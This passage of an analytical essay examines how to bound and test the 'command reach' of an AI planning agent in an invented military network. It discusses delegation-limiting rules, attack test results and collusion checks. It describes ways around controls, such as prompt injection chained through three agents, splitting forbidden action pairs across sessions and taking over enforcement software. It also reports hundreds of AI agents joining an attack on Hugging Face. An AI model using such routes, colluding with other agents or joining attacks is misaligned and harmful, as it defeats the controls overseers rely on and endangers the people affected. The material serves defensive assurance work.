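A deeper problem is that trials at random times can understate the risk from an opponent who adapts. Suppose the limit on P fails only while one of D's two machines is down and the other has taken over its drones, which is the case 5% of the time. Fifty trials at random times would have about an 8% chance of missing the weakness. But an intruder who can crash one of the machines can create that condition, so the limit could fail on the first real attempt even after 50 clean trials.

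Testers can choose the conditions as an opponent would. They could crash one of D's machines on purpose, or start while an administrator is logged in to L. These trials would be more likely to find a breach, but they wouldn't produce a breach rate for ordinary days, because they no longer sample ordinary days. Finding a breach is more useful than knowing that rate when the limit is supposed to hold against a skilled enemy.

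### Comparing predicted reach with attained reach

The best test would compare an estimate of command reach with what a red team achieves. The Swedish experiment did this for machines, but its attackers weren't trying to task military units. DOT&E's public accounts give counts of events and general findings, while the detailed results for each command go into classified reports. A comparison for units could therefore exist but not be public.

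Such a test wouldn't need new technology. Before the attack, an analyst would write down which units P could task, with which orders, and whether a person would have to agree. A red team that hadn't seen the list would then start with control of P. Each unit would keep its own record of the orders it accepted, so the count wouldn't depend on logs that an intruder on D could alter.

If the analyst had listed D's ten drones, the results might look like this:

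| Units the red team tasks from P | What the analyst should conclude |
|---|---|
| 10 drones | the estimate is not too high, though it could still be too low |
| 7 drones | either the estimate is too high or the red team ran out of time |
| 10 drones and 4 aircraft | the estimate is too low, and the map lacks a route to the aircraft |

In the second case, the analyst could test the other three drones with the red team's help. If they refused valid orders from P, the estimate would fall to seven. For indirect command reach, testers could count how many false plans from P the officers at C and F approved. The officers would have to be unaware which plans were false, and the organisers would need a way to stop the aircraft before anyone acted on a false plan.

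The result would apply to the network as it was during the test. At the pace of updates GAO found in one Army corps, the software could change two or three times during a two-week assessment. Testers would have to freeze the software while they worked, or record the version used in each attempt and repeat the important attempts after an update.

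## Whether an estimate can support an assurance claim for an AI agent

A clean test covers the network as it was that week, but people deciding whether to field an AI agent usually want a longer-lasting promise. They may ask for an assurance claim, which is a stated safety or security property supported by an argument and evidence. For the planning agent P in the invented force, the claim might be "This agent can never task more than 25% of the force."

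The figure matches P's direct command reach, which is 10 of 40 units. But "never" extends the claim to every future state of the network, so one overlooked route would make it false.

### Six premises behind one sentence

The claim depends on six premises. The table gives one way each could fail, assuming that C and F handle approvals in their own software.

| Premise | How it could fail | Units an intruder at P could task |
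|---|---|---|
| The inventory lists every node | P holds credentials on an unlisted console that directs 4 aircraft | 14 (35%) |
| The recorded authority links are correct | An administrator has left a credential for F on L | 18 (45%) |
| Delegation adds nothing | P passes work to another agent, which uses its own rights on C | 22 (55%) |
| The set of configurations is bounded | A new rule lets D borrow 4 aircraft | 14 (35%) |
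| Human acceptance is known | Officers approve some of P's bad plans | 18 on average (45%), at the rates used earlier |
| No other compromised agent helps | The intruder also controls an agent with rights on F | 18 between the two agents (45%) |

The premise about human acceptance matters only if the claim covers orders that officers approve on P's advice. Acceptance rates vary too much between kinds of order to support the word "never", so a careful author would limit the claim to direct command reach, which leaves five premises.

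If an analyst is 90% sure of each one, and they hold or fail independently, the chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 59%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the analyst would have to be about 99% sure of each premise. (A false premise doesn't always make the claim false, since an unlisted machine may have no right to task anyone. The 59% is confidence in the argument, not the chance that the claim is true.)

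### Agents on the Army's networks

These premises already matter to US forces. Army Cyber Command, which operates and defends the Army's networks, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer. By 12 October, it had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team made up of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The Army had also received over 100 submissions for Project Griffin, which aims to build a group of agents to defend its networks, and was about to announce two awards.

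Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said the agents first work in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. People check and retrain them, then let them work on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. No public account describes these agents giving orders to units, but an agent that can change network settings might alter which nodes can send orders to which units.

Eubank said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". An outsider can't estimate a failure rate from that record, even with the rule of three, without knowing how many tasks the agents have done and how hard anyone has tried to mislead them. He also described plans to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". This is a sensible way to build trust in a new system, but each reduction creates a configuration that earlier evidence doesn't cover.

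### Authority that shrinks with each handover

Supporters of assurance claims can accept that nobody will predict everything an AI agent does. Engineers can restrict what the agent can do and then prove properties of those restrictions. Some premises would then be rules that machines enforce rather than facts that analysts have to discover.

Muruaga's preprint *Bounded Agents* develops this idea in detail. Each agent's scope consists of four lists: the resources it may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions it may not perform in one session. When an agent delegates work to a helper, software outside the model computes the helper's scope. The helper keeps only the permissions that both agents have and inherits every forbidden combination from both. In the table's example of delegation, the helper would lose its rights on C while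 working for P, because P has no rights on C.

Each agent also has a budget that limits six things, including how many times agents may pass the work on and how much cumulative damage they could do. Every resource gets a damage score from 0 to 1 when engineers install the system. By default, 40% of the score reflects how many people or systems the resource affects, 40% how hard the damage would be to undo, and 20% how sensitive the data is. An agent uses up its budget as it acts. A helper's limit can't exceed its parent's, and whatever the parent has already used counts against the helper too.

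Muruaga's main theorem is that a helper's "blast radius", meaning the resources it may use and can still afford, never extends beyond its parent's:

blast radius (helper) ⊆ blast radius (parent)

The proof is short:

1. Every resource on the helper's list is also on the parent's.
2. The helper's limit is no higher than the parent's, and the spending counted against it is no lower, so it has no more budget left.
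3. Any resource the helper may use and can afford is therefore one the parent may use and can afford.
4. The same argument applies each time a helper delegates to another helper.

Every resource a helper can reach is in P's set, so the helpers' combined set also lies inside P's, as the premise about delegation requires.

Suppose P has a damage limit of 1.0 and has used 0.2, while D scores 0.6 and L scores 0.3. P has 0.8 left, enough for either node. P then creates a helper, and Muruaga's default rule sets the helper's limit at 70% of P's, or 0.7. Subtracting the 0.2 that P has used leaves the helper with 0.5. That is enough for L but not D, so the helper's direct command reach is zero.

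Human approvals are also harder to misuse. An action with a high enough impact score needs a single-use approval tied to that exact action and its details. If P persuaded an officer to approve one flight plan, P couldn't use her approval for another.

### Test results and lost usefulness

Muruaga first checked the rules on 99 invented delegation chains with two to eight handovers, and all gave the expected result. The next tests used public collections of attacks on AI agents. In one collection, all 1,054 attacks succeed when nothing stops them. With the rules in place, none of the 544 attempts to steal data succeeded, but 308 of the 510 attempts to do direct harm still did.

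Another test simulated a fully hijacked model by inserting the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate step:

| Type of attack | Success without the rules | Success with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| destroying things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen of the 609 attacks in this test succeeded despite the rules. Fourteen used the same type of action as the agent's real task. The other four succeeded because the combination they used was missing from the forbidden list. Gaps in that list can let many attacks through. When Muruaga deliberately removed one forbidden pair in the earlier test, the success rate for stealing data rose from zero to 39.9%.

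The rules also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed, by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions. The largest drop under the strict version was in the banking tasks, from 68.8% to 50.0%. A commander who bought P to plan faster would notice a loss of that size and might press for looser rules.

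These are good results for a control whose checks usually take a fraction of a millisecond each. But all the test collections are synthetic, and Muruaga designed the 23 attacks meant to defeat the rules. One of them got through by design, because the system starts a new record for each session and an intruder can split a forbidden combination between two.

The results are also less encouraging for false orders than for stolen data. Stealing data usually takes two steps, reading it and sending it out, and the rules can forbid the combination, whereas a false order to a drone takes only one. If P may task D's drones, an order to fly to the wrong hill is within P's scope, much like the direct harm that succeeded in 308 of 510 cases.

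### A budget for resources, not units

The theorem compares each helper with its parent, so it puts no limit on the agent at the top of the chain. If an administrator gave P rights on C, D and F, the theorem would still hold, and P could task 75% of the force.

It also counts resources rather than units. In the example, P has enough resources to send D one order, which would leave it 0.2, too little for another. But that one order could move all ten drones. If D borrowed four aircraft, the same order could move 14 units, although D's damage score would stay at 0.6 until someone revised it.

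Engineers could fix part of this by attaching to each resource a list of the units that accept orders through it. The proof would then apply to units at any given moment, because a helper with fewer resources than its parent can't give orders to more units, but it wouldn't hold over time if units moved between nodes.

The rules also depend on equipment outside the model. Muruaga assumes that an attacker can't take over the software that makes and enforces the decisions, forge its signatures or alter its records. An intruder who controlled that software could give P any rights. On a military network, the software would be an obvious target, so an analyst should estimate the software's command reach as well as P's.

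The system also blocks any action it can't record. That is sound practice in an office, but an enemy who jammed the link to the record store could stop P from sending any orders. The force would then have to choose between losing P and relaxing the rule.

### Influence outside the chain of delegation

P can affect another agent without delegating anything to it. Suppose an AI agent at C reads stock records from L and moves aircraft using its own rights. P could change a record on L, and C's agent might move aircraft in response.

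Parisel tries to catch such cases in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* by measuring how widely an agent's authority spreads across an organisation. The organisation is a tree, with the whole at the top and its departments below. The distance between two actions is

distance = sensitivity multiplier × 2^−(2k + 1)

where k is the depth of the smallest branch that contains both resources, and the multiplier runs from 1 to 2. If two resources have nothing in common except the top of the tree, k is 0 and the distance is at least 0.5. Each extra level they share divides the tree part by four.

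An agent's direct radius is the largest distance between any two of its own actions. Its effective radius also includes the actions of every agent it can influence. In Parisel's worked example, a finance agent has a direct radius of about 0.055, but it can write to a queue that an engineering agent reads, which raises its effective radius to about 0.219. Someone who reviewed only the finance agent's own permissions would miss that fourfold increase.

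The radius still doesn't measure how many units might act for P. If L is in one branch of the invented force and C, D and F are in another, with a multiplier of 1.75 for all four, P's rights on D and L give it a direct radius of 1.75 × 0.5 = 0.875. If P can also influence agents at C and F, the number of units that might act for it rises from 10 to 30, but its effective radius is still 0.875 because the most distant pair hasn't changed.

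Parisel's test for collusion is more useful here. It flags a pair of agents when one can approve the other's proposed actions and either can influence the other. In the worked example, one agent supplies the evidence that a second agent reviews before releasing something to the first. The test flags them even though both stay within their individual limits. An army that let an AI agent approve P's flight plans could use the test to check whether P also writes the data the approvals depend on.

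A flagged pair might never do any harm. Parisel also leaves out time and the delay before a revoked right disappears, and gives no numerical limit on what a group of agents could do together.

### Agents that share a model

Two agents can also fail together without any contact if they run on the same model. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends the attack graph tool MulVAL to cover groups of AI agents. It records which agents exchange data, what each can contact outside the group, and which model each runs on. It attaches known flaws to the model, so one recorded flaw can affect every agent that uses that model. An agent's own defences still matter, because several of the rules apply only if a particular safeguard is missing.

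The researchers tested MulVAL on a trip planner and an email responder whose agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. In the trip planner, a planted instruction passed through three agents and ended as directions to an unsafe place. MulVAL drew a graph of the attack, but the researchers had written rules for it. The test therefore shows that MulVAL can represent such an attack, which is easier than discovering a new one.

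The data is also limited. When Gandhi and colleagues wrote the paper, their database of flaws had 44 records, drawn from three other papers and their own attacks. They estimate an agent's potential impact from its number of connections, which in a military force would confuse the nodes an agent can reach over the network with those it can command.

Shared flaws can undermine a claim that is true of every agent separately. Suppose the force replaces P with six copies of one agent, and each copy can task a different five of the 30 networked units. Each copy has a direct command reach of 12.5%, below 25%, but an intruder who hijacked all six could task 75% of the force. If a planted message has a 2% chance of hijacking any given copy, the chance that it hijacks all six is about 1 in 16 billion if the copies fail independently, but 1 in 50 if a message that works on one works on all of them.

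Real copies probably fall in between, because they read different documents and have different instructions. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. A claim about P should therefore come with another about the combined reach of all agents that share its model.

### The case against security numbers

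Some researchers doubt that anyone can support such numbers. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed attempts to measure security between 1981 and 2008 and found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". Few researchers had compared their methods with evidence from working systems, and many had borrowed assumptions from other fields without showing that they suited security. Reliability engineers, for example, often assume that parts fail at random, but an intruder chooses what to attack. Verendel's thesis, *Some Problems in Quantified Security* (2010), continued the work on validation and examined how people make decisions using such numbers.

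The security writer Adam Shostack, in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, replied that the hypothesis was too broad. He argued that no number can correctly represent a person's health, but many aspects of health are worth measuring, and an imperfect measurement can still lead to improvements. One reader of the post defended the survey, pointing out that Verendel was criticising only attempts to measure security as a whole. Another predicted that a repeat of the survey in 2019 would find many more papers and still no firm conclusion.

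Verendel's criticism applies to much of the evidence on command reach. The Swedish test of MulVAL was the kind of comparison the survey called for, and the tool's predictions did worse than chance. But Shostack's reply is also reasonable, because the number of units that accept P's orders today is closer to a blood-pressure reading than to a score for overall health.

*SoK*, the survey of trust and authorization in AI agents, provides a mathematical objection. It proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever break a fixed set of permissions. If a perfect checker existed, someone could give it an agent that runs an arbitrary program and deletes a protected file only if that program finishes. The checker's answer would reveal whether the program finishes, which no general method can determine.

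The proof rules out a perfect checker for behaviour, but it doesn't rule out access controls. A drone that rejects every message from P will do so whatever P sends. An assurance claim can therefore avoid the objection if it is about which orders the drones accept rather than what P intends.

### Claims the evidence can carry

In keynote slides, Sanders distinguishes using security numbers to compare designs from using them to give users guarantees. The evidence on command reach is much better for comparing designs, because a mistake often affects both sides of the comparison. Suppose engineers consider splitting D so that P can task five drones instead of ten, and everyone has overlooked the console that directs four aircraft. The true figures are 14 units before the split and 9 after it, so both estimates are too low by four, but they still correctly show that the split reduces P's reach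 by five.

A guarantee has to be narrower than the original claim. It might read, "On 1 November 2026, with the listed software and credentials, no more than 10 of the force's 40 units accept an order from P without a person's approval."

Analysts could check this by working backwards from the units. They would read from each networked unit's equipment which senders it accepts, then find out whether P holds rights on any of those senders. This makes the inventory premise easier to satisfy, because the analysts start from a list of units rather than a list of computers. The forgotten console would appear as a sender that four aircraft accept.

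Testers could then send each of the 30 networked units a harmless version of every kind of order. With three kinds, that makes 90 tests. Because these would cover the whole networked force, nobody would have to infer a breach rate from a sample. The guarantee still wouldn't cover an intruder who starts at P and takes over another node through a software flaw.

| Claim | What it depends on | Can the evidence support it? |
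|---|---|---|
| Splitting D lowers P's direct command reach | the same method and assumptions for both designs | yes |
| On a named date, at most 10 of 40 units accept P's orders without approval | a check of every unit and of P's credentials | yes |
| P's helpers can't use a resource that P can't | enforcement software that no intruder controls | yes, if that condition holds |
| P's peak reach stays at or below 35% while D may borrow four aircraft | something outside D that enforces the limit | yes, until the rules change |
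| All agents that share P's model can task at most 25% between them | every agent's rights, and which units they have in common | only if the combined count is that low |
| P can never task more than 25% | every premise, for every future network | no |

Counting the units a group of agents could task if they all failed is fairly easy, but estimating how likely they are to fail together is much harder. An assurance claim that relies on joint failure being unlikely would therefore have little support.

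Each supportable claim needs an expiry date. *Accountable partial understanding* lists six conditions for relying on a system that nobody fully understands, including stated assumptions, visible unknowns and upkeep as the system changes. It also proposes measuring "invalidation latency", presumably the time between an assumption failing and someone withdrawing the claim that depended on it.

For P, that time would need to be short. If the force's software changed as often as it did in the Army corps GAO studied, a claim tied to particular versions might last less than a week. The claim could list the events that cancel it, such as an update to D, a new credential for P, a looser guardrail or a new version of the model. After any of these, P would lose its rights on D until somebody repeated the check.
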